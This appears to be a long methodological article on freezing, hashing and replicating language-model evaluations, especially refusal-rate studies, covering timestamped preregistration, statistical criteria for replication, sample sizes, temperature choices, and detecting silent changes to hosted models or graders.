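| Weinberger and Hozez | Every prompt template printed in the paper | Commits in the authors' repository |
| *Physics Literacy* | The plan for each round | Git tags |
| Xu and Chen, fourth study | The preregistration | A public registry, then a Git commit |
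| Panossian | Plan, software, requests, scores and results | Timestamp authority, OpenTimestamps, NIST beacon |

Weinberger and Hozez compare the digests of the prompts printed in their paper with those in the run ledger, their record of what each run used. An automatic test warns them if the printed prompts are out of date. This catches a common error, in which researchers revise a prompt during a project and print the wrong version. The exact wording mattered here because the study varied it. Asking for several approaches multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 in the six open models.

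Git dates are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from the author's computer, the author can set them to anything, and the history can be rewritten before anyone else has a copy. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) nevertheless calls the Git timestamp an "immutable mark". A commit is better evidence once it is on a server the author doesn't control. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) pushed each frozen plan from the local repository before running the held-out test on the model concerned. For their fourth study, Xu and Chen registered the plan with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry, four minutes before committing it.

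These teams also show how easily a freeze can go wrong. The compression team wrote a program to block publication unless a plan predated the experiment, but never connected it. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports that the study failed its own check of the plan's timing. One run manifest is timestamped 12:08 UTC, but the team did not freeze the analysis plan until 15:50 that day.

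Failing to hash every request in advance had the most serious consequences in Xu and Chen's fourth study. In their plan, they committed to listing digests of every rendered request before the first replication call. Their software instead rendered each evaluation's requests just before sending them, and saved the digests only on the rented machine that ran the study. Under the plan's rules, any recorded deviation made all the results merely descriptive. The team accepted that this was a deviation after an independent review, when they had already seen the results. All 8,426 numbers in the analysis stayed the same, but five of the twelve claims no longer counted as having met the preregistered criteria. The team could have avoided this by rendering every prompt in a rehearsal before the freeze.

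Rules can also be too strict for the software. Panossian required every sample to finish on the first attempt. During the second stage, three runs stopped because a routine check of the stored timestamps took longer than 30 seconds. The check didn't involve a model, and the runs finished normally when repeated. However, the stage had failed one of its 13 validity checks, and a raw data file still labels it "INVALID". A rule allowing retries after local faults would have made several pages of explanation unnecessary.

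When a plan has to change, the safest course is to leave the old file alone and freeze a dated amendment beside it. *Don't Pick a Winner* did this after finding a flaw in its measurements. The amendment added a new scoring method, kept all the original metrics, and stated which results the team had and had not seen by then.

### What a digest does not show

An outsider can't check a published digest without the file. The owner may have lost the file or may never release it, and the digest won't show either problem. The best remedy is to deposit the materials in a public archive and have someone outside the team download them and recompute the digests. If the materials must stay private, an independent custodian can hold a copy. This protects against loss, but other readers still have to trust the custodian.

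A digest also doesn't show how many other attempts there were. An evaluator could freeze and timestamp 20 valid runs and publish only one. In the invented evaluation, the less consistent model's refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points when each request is sent once. The lowest of 20 such runs would average about 56%, although the expected rate is 62%. Dropping entire prompt sets could distort the result more, because the sets would differ as well as the outputs.

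A complete register of attempts helps. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* lists its frozen protocols with their outcomes, including one that found no effect and one that the team never ran. Panossian sealed the study four times and reports the three abandoned attempts, with a timestamped explanation of each in the next sealed plan. The third attempt had sent all 320 requests but produced no scores when Panossian found that the next command could not run. Panossian acknowledges that lessons from the failed attempts could still have influenced the final design, and that the record cannot rule out secret calls to the models outside the official software. Selecting the prompts with a later beacon value limits this kind of search for favourable results, though an evaluator could still drop an entire run.

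Digests of outputs also don't identify the model that produced them. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can hash its weights, as in the Laya study. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) check such a hash before each training run in *Writability and the Pathway*. This confirms which model was loaded, but linking a particular output to that model takes further evidence, such as an exact rerun. Evaluators can't hash a hosted model's weights because they don't have access to them.

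Finally, freezing a prompt does not make it a good one. In Xu and Chen's second study, an automatic search for better instructions raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 34 points on the questions about ageing and survival, and the gain held up on separate questions. But the two improved versions scored 54.0% and 54.5%, while always giving the single best answer would have scored 53.9%. The gain was replicable but was not evidence that the model could answer the questions. Comparing the score with that of a constant answer takes minutes and would reveal the same problem in other evaluations.

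A null result needs a positive control, which is a case where the effect is known to exist, to confirm that the test can detect it. Panossian's study found no support for its hypothesis but had no positive control, and Panossian concedes that the test may not have been sensitive enough. As a positive control, an evaluation of refusals could include a few requests that the model almost always refuses and a few that it almost always answers. If the grader doesn't separate the two groups, there is little point in replicating the rest.

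## How many outputs to sample and what counts as a replication

Suppose a second evaluator sends each of the 200 frozen requests from the invented evaluation to the same model five times, applies the frozen grader and finds 580 refusals instead of 620, a refusal rate of 58% instead of 62%. Whether this replicates the original result depends on the criterion, which the evaluators should have fixed beforehand, and on how much the rate would vary by chance.

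### What to compare

The strictest candidate criterion compares the most common category for each prompt across the two runs. On borderline prompts, it fails models that haven't changed. If evaluators sort outputs only into refusals and non-refusals, two five-output runs of the less consistent model described earlier would have the same majority on only about 60% of the requests. The criterion can also pass a model that has changed. If the model refused every request five times out of five in the first run and three times out of five in the second, all 200 majorities would match even though the refusal rate fell from 100% to 60%.

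Comparing overall refusal rates avoids both problems but ignores which requests the model refuses. A model that started refusing 30 medical questions and stopped refusing 30 questions about weapons would keep the same overall rate. An evaluator would notice the change only by comparing refusal rates within each topic, or by finding that more requests switched between refused and answered than chance predicts.

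Comparing the whole distribution over categories shows some changes that a single category's rate does not. For example, refusals could stay at 62% while partial compliance falls from 14% to 4% and full compliance rises from 24% to 34%. The usual chi-squared test for such changes treats all 1,000 outputs as independent, although they come from only 200 prompts. With enough outputs, it also finds statistically significant differences that are too small to matter.

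When the finding is a ranking of models, it may be natural to compare the order. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models a set of value-laden choices, then retested 11 of them in Russian and at a second temperature. The rank order held up across these changes even when absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, so an ordering can replicate when the individual rates don't. The order is less reliable when models are closely matched. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Such neighbours could easily swap places in a rerun even if neither model had changed.

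The loosest criterion for replication is that both runs support the same conclusion. Whether they do can depend on how the conclusion is phrased, and two runs that share an error can agree on a false conclusion.

### Recovering a distribution of results

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat a single run as one draw from a distribution. They want researchers to repeat a task several times and report the centre and spread of the results. They count a replication as successful if its results fall within margins fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original mean. They also ask for similar margins for the spread, the number of items that change label, and any later estimates that use the labels.

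Accepting a replication if its score is within two standard deviations of the original mean suits models that can't repeat their own text, but the margin is a poor one when the original study had few runs. In one task, on political advertising, three runs of Gemma 4 had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so a fourth run that scored 0.516 would fail, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. Three runs also give an unreliable estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a fourth run of an unchanged model would fall outside the margin about 23% of the time, instead of the 5% one might expect.

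A prediction interval allows for the small number of runs. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use it to predict the mean score of n′ future runs from n past ones:

x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here x̄ is the mean of the past scores, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three past runs and one future run, the 95% interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. The interval still widens as the original scores get noisier, which makes a careless study easier to replicate than a careful one, a flaw that a margin in percentage points doesn't have.

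Neither kind of margin protects against bias, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera themselves warn. They had language models label US legislators' tweets as civil or uncivil, using ten combinations of model and prompt, then estimated how incivility differed between the parties. The coefficient for Republicans was negative with human labels but positive with all ten sets of model labels, and statistically significant in eight of those ten. Someone who replicated one of these analyses with another of the models would probably have confirmed the wrong sign. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera corrected the estimates by hand-labelling a random 10 or 20% of the tweets, but the corrected intervals were much wider.

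### Variance between and within prompts

Let p_i be the probability that the model refuses prompt i. The within-prompt variance W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the prompts, and the between-prompt variance B is the variance of p_i from one prompt to another. If an evaluator draws n prompts from a larger population and collects K outputs for each, the variance of the measured refusal rate is

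(B + W/K) / n

This decomposition comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split, under the names "data noise" for the between-prompt part and "prediction noise" for the within-prompt part. When a second run uses the same prompts, their differences no longer contribute to chance variation between the runs. The variance of each rate is then just

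W / (nK)

For a yes-or-no category, B and W add up to r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate. At 62% this is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. Suppose that the stored outputs of the invented evaluation give W = 0.06 and B = 0.1756. The model is then mostly consistent from one output to the next. (For the two extreme models described earlier, W would be 0 and 0.232.)

The estimate of W is the average of x(K − x) / (K(K − 1)) across prompts, where x is the number of refusals among a prompt's K outputs. The estimate of B is the variance of the observed refusal rates across prompts, minus W/K. Both estimates require at least two outputs per prompt. The expected flip rate between two single outputs for the same prompt is 2W, here 12%.

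The standard error of the difference between two runs, assuming the same variances in both, depends on which prompts the second run used:

- On the same prompts it is √(2 × 0.06 / 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points.
- On fresh prompts from the same population it is √(2 × (0.1756 + 0.06/5) / 200), or 4.3 points.

The drop from 62% to 58% is therefore 3.7 standard errors if both runs used the same prompts and 0.9 if the second used fresh ones. On the same prompts, a drop that large is unlikely to arise by chance, so the evaluator should look for a change in the model, the settings or the grader. The runs are compatible if the prompts were fresh, because a new set of 200 requests may well be slightly easier or harder to refuse.

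The usual formula, which treats the 1,000 outputs of each run as independent, would give a standard error of 2.2 points. That is twice the correct figure if the replication uses the same prompts and half the correct figure if it uses fresh ones.

Prompts may also be related to one another. Miller examined a reading-comprehension test in which several questions share a passage, and found that accounting for this overlap tripled the standard error. If the 200 requests came from 20 templates, an evaluator who wants to generalize beyond those templates should treat each template as one unit.

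The figure of 1.1 points is also correct only if repeated outputs vary independently. Some hosted services give more consistent outputs within a day than between days, so five outputs collected from them in one afternoon understate how much the rate will vary. Spreading the repeats over several days would help.

NIST recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each item's difficulty along with the model's performance. In NIST's tests with 22 models on three benchmarks, this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages when the results were meant to generalize to the wider population of questions. It also separates the sources of variance. For a comparison on the same frozen prompts, the simpler formulas above are usually enough.

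### Testing for equivalence

The four-point difference on the same prompts is probably real, but it might be too small to matter. Evaluators can settle this with an equivalence margin, the largest difference they decided in advance to treat as unimportant. In an equivalence test, they assume that the true difference is at least as large as the margin and check whether the data rule this out. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

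The interval on the same prompts is 4 ± 1.645 × 1.1, or 2.2 to 5.8 points. It includes values on both sides of a five-point margin, so the evaluators have shown neither equivalence nor a difference of more than five points. They can report that the refusal rate fell by about two to six points, and that they would need more outputs to tell whether the difference is within the margin. With a six-point margin, the same data would have counted as a successful replication, so evaluators have to fix the margin before the run.

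On fresh prompts the interval is −3.1 to 11.1 points. The difference is not significant by an ordinary test, but that doesn't establish a replication, because the data are also compatible with a fall of 11 points. A non-significant difference can mean that the runs agree or that there was too little data to tell. If the evaluators had tested only 20 fresh prompts per run, with one output each, even 12 refusals in the first run and 7 in the second (60% against 35%) would not differ significantly. Counting any non-significant difference as a replication would therefore make replication easiest to claim in very small studies.

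A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to count as a failed replication. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through each of two services, Microsoft's and OpenAI's, on 100 simple questions about compass directions. The mean scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a statistically significant difference. The 90% interval for the difference is roughly 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the two services would pass an equivalence test with a margin of only two points.

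A sensible margin is smaller than any difference that would change a decision, but wide enough for the planned run to have a fair chance of passing. With 200 frozen prompts and five outputs each, an unchanged model would pass more than 99% of the time with a five-point margin and 80% of the time with a margin of about 3.2 points. Because grader errors make observed differences smaller than real ones, the margin for observed rates should be slightly narrower than the true difference that would matter.

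### How many outputs to collect

The best use of a fixed budget depends on whether the second evaluator will use the same prompts. For the invented model, 1,000 outputs per run could be divided as follows.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Standard error of the difference, same prompts | Standard error of the difference, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.1 points | 2.9 points |
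| 200 | 5 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.1 points | 8.5 points |

If a replication uses the same prompts, only the total number of outputs matters, but if it uses fresh prompts, it is much better to have many prompts with few outputs each. Two outputs per prompt is a reasonable minimum in either case, because B and W can't be separated with only one. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from another analysis, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats per item raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

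Replicating on fresh prompts can require a surprisingly large sample. To give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing a five-point equivalence test, each run would need about 1,300 prompts with five outputs each, or 1,600 prompts with one. If the original run had only 200 prompts, even a replication with unlimited fresh prompts could not show equivalence, because the uncertainty of the original rate alone gives a 90% interval of just over five points each way. An original evaluator who wants others to test the result on new prompts needs a large set from the start.

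For detecting a difference δ between two models A and B on the same prompts, with the aim of generalizing to other prompts, Miller gives the required number of prompts as

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the models' true rates. The first bracket is about 7.85 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. With ω² = 1/9 and no within-prompt variance, detecting a three-point difference requires 969 prompts. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 prompts, increasing the outputs per prompt from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain is large because two thirds of the variance in each model's single-output scores is within prompts, compared with a quarter in the invented evaluation.

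These formulas rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation estimates uncertainty poorly for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The invented set of 200 prompts is close to that limit, so checking the intervals by simulation would be prudent. Exact binomial methods are safer for a few dozen prompts with one output each.

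#### Advice from repeated runs

Claims about individual prompts require more outputs. Larsen took the five responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each harmful prompt at each temperature, drew one or three of them at random, and checked whether their majority category matched that of all five.

| Temperature | One response | Three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
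| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one response per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten if the evaluator pools several temperatures. These numbers are probably too low for a set of borderline requests, because the model refused most of Larsen's prompts consistently, and Larsen compared the drawn responses with a set of five that included them, which inflates the agreement. If a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 65 outputs for a 95% chance that most of them are refusals. Few evaluators can sample that many outputs for every prompt, which is a good reason to base a replication on rates.

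Blackwell and colleagues looked at the overall score instead. They gave six models from 2024 the 100 simple questions and a larger set of 5,760, up to 30 times each. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three runs to get a prediction interval no wider than one percentage point. Their interval covers only reruns of the same questions, so it leaves out the between-prompt variance. One-word answers may also vary less between runs than refusals do. An evaluator can still use their stopping rule on any task by adding runs until the interval is narrow enough.

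### The argument against temperature zero

Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature zero because it reduces the number of repeats needed. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. He argues that it can bias the result or turn within-prompt variance into between-prompt variance, which extra outputs can't average out.

Miller's first case is a true/false test in which the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the true rates are spread uniformly over the prompts from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With K samples, the variance per prompt is

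1/12 + 1/(6K)

This variance is 1/4 with one output per prompt, 1/6 with two and about 0.117 with five. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. W falls to zero but B rises to 1/4, so the variance is 1/4 however many outputs the evaluator collects. The two settings are equally precise with one output per prompt, and temperature 1 is more precise with two or more. With 200 prompts and five outputs each, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points at temperature 1 and 3.5 at temperature zero.

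In the second case, the true rates run from 1/3 to 1. Temperature zero now raises the average too, from 2/3 to 3/4, and it raises B about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Didenko and colleagues describe a single case in which the variance goes from 1/12 to 1/4 and the mean from 2/3 to 3/4. They seem to have merged the two cases, since the mean stays at 1/2 in the case where the variance goes from 1/12 to 1/4.

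The bias could be much larger in an evaluation of refusals. The less consistent model in the invented evaluation refuses each request with probability 0.6 or 0.8. If greedy decoding picked the more probable category each time, the model would refuse all 200 requests. Every rerun would give a refusal rate of 100%, although people who use the model at its normal temperature would see 62%. Blackwell and colleagues' own data include a milder example, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger set of questions rose from 55% to 59% when they set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed.

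Miller's cases are simplified. In a long answer, always taking the most probable next token may not lead to the most probable category, so the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict. His variance argument also concerns estimates for a wider population of prompts. On the same frozen prompts, temperature zero does make a rate easier to repeat, which was Blackwell and colleagues' aim. But unless the claim is explicitly about the model at temperature zero, it is better to keep the ordinary temperature and sample repeatedly.

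### Rare behaviours

If a model does something in 0.2% of its outputs, there is a 13.5% chance (0.998^1,000) that 1,000 independent outputs will contain no case of it. A replication with no cases is therefore compatible with an original run that had two. It takes about 1,500 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If N independent outputs contain no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/N, which is 0.3% for 1,000 outputs.

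Repeated outputs to the same prompt provide less evidence than outputs to different prompts if the behaviour is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 500 triggers it every time and the others never do. The overall rate is 0.2%, but an evaluator who collects five outputs for each of 200 new prompts will miss the behaviour 67% of the time (0.998^200).

A margin in percentage points is useless for rare behaviours, because a rise from 0.2% to 4% is twentyfold but still falls within a five-point margin. A ratio, such as a doubling, is a better margin, but an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% requires about 12,000 independent outputs in each run.

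For a dangerous behaviour, the evaluator may care more about whether a persistent user can obtain it. If a prompt produces it with probability p, the chance of at least one case in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Larsen estimated that, among prompts for which a model had complied at least once in 20 responses, the median prompt would take two tries to get the model to comply. The chance of at least one case rises with k, so a replication has to use the same number of tries as the original.

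### Testing several categories at once

Some codebooks have ten or more categories. If an evaluator tests ten categories for a difference at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Category shares are not quite independent, since they add up to 100%, but the problem is much the same. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten would use 0.5%.

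Equivalence tests have the reverse problem. Requiring all ten categories to pass needs no correction, because it doesn't make a false claim of replication more likely, but it does make a true replication harder to demonstrate. If each category of an unchanged model independently has a 90% chance of passing, all ten will pass only about 35% of the time. It is better to name one or two primary categories in advance, plan the sample size around them, and report the others without judging whether they replicated.

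### Does a frozen prompt test only its own wording?

One possible objection is that this precision applies to only one arbitrary wording. If a model refuses "Write me a doctor's note" but answers "Draft a sick note from a physician", a replication with the first prompt will confirm a refusal that is weak evidence of how the model handles such requests in general.

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose sampling the prompt's wording. The evaluator first defines a space of changes that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrased instructions, different labels for the answer options, extra spaces, or another order of the solved examples. To decide how many versions to test, the evaluator runs a reference model on a large sample of N versions and checks how far the mean and variance of the scores in smaller subsets deviate from those of the full sample. The evaluator then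 uses the smallest subset size that keeps the deviation within a tolerance ε, with probability of at least 1 − δ, for every model. Lior and colleagues set N = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, which means they accept a 10% risk that the mean score deviates by more than one percentage point.

They applied this to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on three question-answering benchmarks. All five models' scores varied with the wording, and their ranges often overlapped too much to show which model was best. Someone could have picked a wording to support a preferred ranking. The number of versions needed differed between models and between benchmarks. In their tests, the number needed for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was a safe upper estimate for its 70B relative, so planning takes less compute. They didn't study how the number depends on the size of the benchmark, and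 made only an initial comparison of greedy decoding with sampling.

The evidence on rankings is mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite PromptEval, which tested 100 prompt templates on one of the same benchmarks. The best and worst templates differed by about 10% on an average subject, but model rankings averaged over subjects stayed largely the same. The results may differ because Lior and colleagues' models had closer scores.

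The objection is a good one, but evaluators can address it and still freeze their prompts. They can write, say, 20 wordings of each request, have people check that they mean the same thing, select five at random, and freeze and hash those. Sampling each of the five once takes the same number of outputs as sampling a single wording five times. The replication uses the same 1,000 prompts, so its standard error is still about 1.1 points if W is similar, and the refusal rate now depends more on the requests than on their phrasing. Evaluators need a few extra repeats to separate the effect of wording from that of sampling.

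Quirks in the wording of individual requests partly cancel out over 200 requests, but a system prompt or template applies to all of them and can shift the overall rate. Sampling several versions of this shared text is therefore worthwhile, even if each request keeps a single wording.

Preserving meaning in a paraphrase is harder for borderline requests than for exam questions. A polite or clinical phrasing may suggest a different purpose, and a model could reasonably respond to it differently. The people who check the paraphrases therefore need a written rule for what must stay fixed, including any stated purpose. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of wording in the original pool. Twenty paraphrases by one language model will probably resemble each other more than twenty requests typed by different people.

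## Repeating an evaluation after the model or grader has changed

An equivalence margin is only useful if both runs measured the same model with the same grader. If the runs are months apart, the provider may have changed the model, retired it or replaced it with another under the same name. If the refusal rate then falls from 62% to 50%, the original figure may still have been correct when the evaluator published it.

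### How a hosted model changes under one name

The model name in a request is often an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. Names that include a version number are safer, but providers can redirect those too. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The company's public changelog mentioned this, but an evaluator who hadn't read it could have repeated a run on the wrong model without noticing. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the switch from the outputs alone.

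A provider can also change the system prompt or serving infrastructure without changing the model. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of the Grok model on X three times, because of rogue employees or bad updates. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the refusal rate had been 20 percentage points lower on the affected requests than on the rest, the overall rate would have fallen by only 3.2 points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for sampling noise.

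To save money, providers may quantize a model, which means storing its parameters in fewer bits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed any optimization that alters the outputs.

Unofficial resellers add another layer between the user and the model, which the user can't inspect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports significant differences in performance between official services and "shadow APIs", which claim to provide access to the same models. An evaluator who uses a shadow API may understate the official model's risk, or report a success rate for attacks that doesn't replicate on the official service.

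### How often endpoints change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each an address at which a provider offers a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of changing at least once in six months.

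The rate varied widely between providers. The companies that mainly host open-weight models together had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.1 per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 per endpoint per year, and OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none.

These changes are only suspected, since the team says it contacted four providers and none confirmed a change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It probably missed small changes because it used a strict threshold, and it would miss a safety filter that reacts only to dangerous requests, because such a filter wouldn't affect the reply to "x".

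The test in the 2026 study needs only the output text, so it also works on endpoints that don't return token probabilities. The researchers sent prompts at temperature zero for which the two most likely tokens were almost tied, so that even a slight change in the model would usually put one clearly ahead. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The two studies used different tests on different endpoints, so the higher figure doesn't show that changes became more frequent.

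### What snapshots and fingerprints establish

A snapshot is a dated, named version of a hosted model that the provider says it will not change. Using one avoids the most obvious problem, which is a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. There is some evidence that providers keep this promise. The 2025 study detected no change in OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, but it did detect a change in GPT-4o on Azure over the same months. An evaluator should therefore record which company served the model as well as the snapshot's name.

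A snapshot name is only the provider's statement about the model. It may not cover the number format, the hardware, or any filters and instructions the provider adds around the model. Once the provider retires a snapshot, outsiders can re-grade the stored outputs but can't regenerate them.

The system fingerprints that some providers return with each reply are more useful for flagging a possible change than for ruling one out. A new fingerprint doesn't show what changed or whether the change affected behaviour. Because fingerprints change often, treating every new one as a failed replication would make most repeat runs uninterpretable. An unchanged fingerprint is weak evidence of stability because users can't check what it covers.

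### Attempts to repeat published studies

Missing code or data can prevent a replication whether or not the model has changed. Researchers reviewed 86 software-engineering articles from two 2024 conferences and found that 65 had used OpenAI's services. Of those 65, 18 came with code and data that looked fit to rerun, but only 5 were complete enough to run. The researchers repeated parts of these five studies up to 30 times each. They partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

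Most of the failures had causes unrelated to language models. Of the 86 articles, 35 came with no code or data and another 15 came with too little to use. Among the 18 promising ones, the common obstacles were missing files, conflicting library versions and faulty code. At least four depended on models that OpenAI had since retired, and ten didn't give the exact model version.

One of the failed reproductions shows why the version matters. The original article reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages, but 15 new runs gave a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large. The article identified the model only as "GPT-4", so the replicators had to choose a version. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, so nobody can now tell how much of the gap comes from the model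 version or the rebuilt software.

None of the five studies reproduced fully, but full reproduction was a hard standard to meet. The replicators checked whether each original value fell within the 95% range of their new runs. In one of the partial successes, 25 of 32 values passed. Even if nothing had changed, all 32 would pass only about 19% of the time (0.95^32), assuming the values are independent.

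#### Labelling the same texts for months

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) tested stability over time more directly. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's summary, the team gave the same model the same labelling tasks repeatedly over several months, and separately repeated one task many times. In both cases, the labels varied enough to affect later statistical estimates. Over repeated rounds, language models varied more than human crowd workers, except for an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own machine, which varied less.

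Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but object that the human comparison was uneven, because it set several models against a single pool of crowd workers, which will vary less. They would prefer to compare several models with several pools, for example by hiring three new research assistants each month.

The objection is fair when comparing how consistently people and models code. It matters less to someone repeating an evaluation, who needs to know whether one model's labels stay the same over time. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the variation in labels over months with the variation among runs on a single day, because only variation beyond the single-day level is evidence that the model has changed.

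#### Prompting techniques that stopped working

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested five prompting techniques that, according to earlier studies, alter models' reasoning. They hand-picked 750 reasoning tasks without obvious errors and gave them to six models in June 2024, at temperature zero.

| Technique | Original claim | Result in 2024 |
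|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up by about 36% on average | No overall change |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | Better answers | Up 1%, not significant |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for uneducated users | No significant difference |
| Adding emotional appeals | Better answers | Up 1%, not significant |
| Repeating the question | Accuracy up by 2.5 to 2.9% | Significant only for the two Llama 3 models |

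The result for "step by step" is unlikely to be due to chance, given the size of the original effect. However, Vaugrante and colleagues used newer models and different tasks, so the original claim may have been true of the models of 2022. They note that recent models often reason in steps without being asked, although the effect was also missing for GPT-3.5, which often doesn't. The six models they tested are now old too, so the table doesn't show which techniques work today.

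The result for repeating the question is weaker evidence against the original. Vaugrante and colleagues appear to have used a kind of chi-squared test for which, if a model gets 80% of 750 tasks right, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A true gain of 2.7 points would therefore be significant only about a quarter of the time. Pairing the answers to each task would have made the test more sensitive.

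### When the grader has changed

A new version of the grader can alter a comparison even if nobody reruns the evaluated models. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes to a toxicity-scoring service had altered published comparisons. This can happen when researchers score a newer model's outputs with the current service and compare the results with older published scores. If the service has become more lenient in the meantime, the newer model looks safer even if its outputs are just as toxic.

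The remedy is to grade all the stored outputs with one version of the grader. If the original grader is no longer available, the stored outputs can still serve as a bridge between the two versions. Suppose that the invented evaluation gives these results:

| Outputs | Grader | Refusals per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 620 |
| Original | New | 590 |
| Regenerated | New | 560 |

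The published rate appears to have fallen by six points. Three of those points come from the change of grader, because the outputs in the first two rows are the same. The other three come from differences between the outputs, as measured by the new grader. An evaluator who had kept only the original percentages couldn't have separated the two effects.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

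Gao, Liang and Guestrin call the general problem "model equality testing". The tester collects outputs for the same prompts from a reference and from the endpoint in question, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or stored outputs from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

The test needs a measure of similarity, k, between two outputs to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin count the positions at which the two texts have the same token or character. If y and y′ are two old outputs and z and z′ are two new ones, the distance between the sets is

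D = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

Suppose two old outputs match at 12 positions on average, two new outputs at 14, and an old and a new output at 10. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10), or 6. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

To judge whether 6 is large, the tester pools the old and new outputs for each prompt, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes D. If only 8 of 1,000 such shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.008, which is good evidence of a difference.

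With about ten outputs for each of 20 to 25 prompts, this test detected changes such as quantization with a median probability of 77%. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as different from the files Meta released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from the released model about as much as a different model would.

The same formula works for behaviour categories. If k is 1 when two outputs fall in the same category and 0 otherwise, D becomes the sum over categories of (p_c − q_c)², where p_c and q_c are the old and new shares of category c. Changes in wording that don't change these shares have no effect on D. If a model fails the test on text but passes it on categories, the model has probably changed, though the original finding may still hold.

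#### A cheaper test with fixed choices

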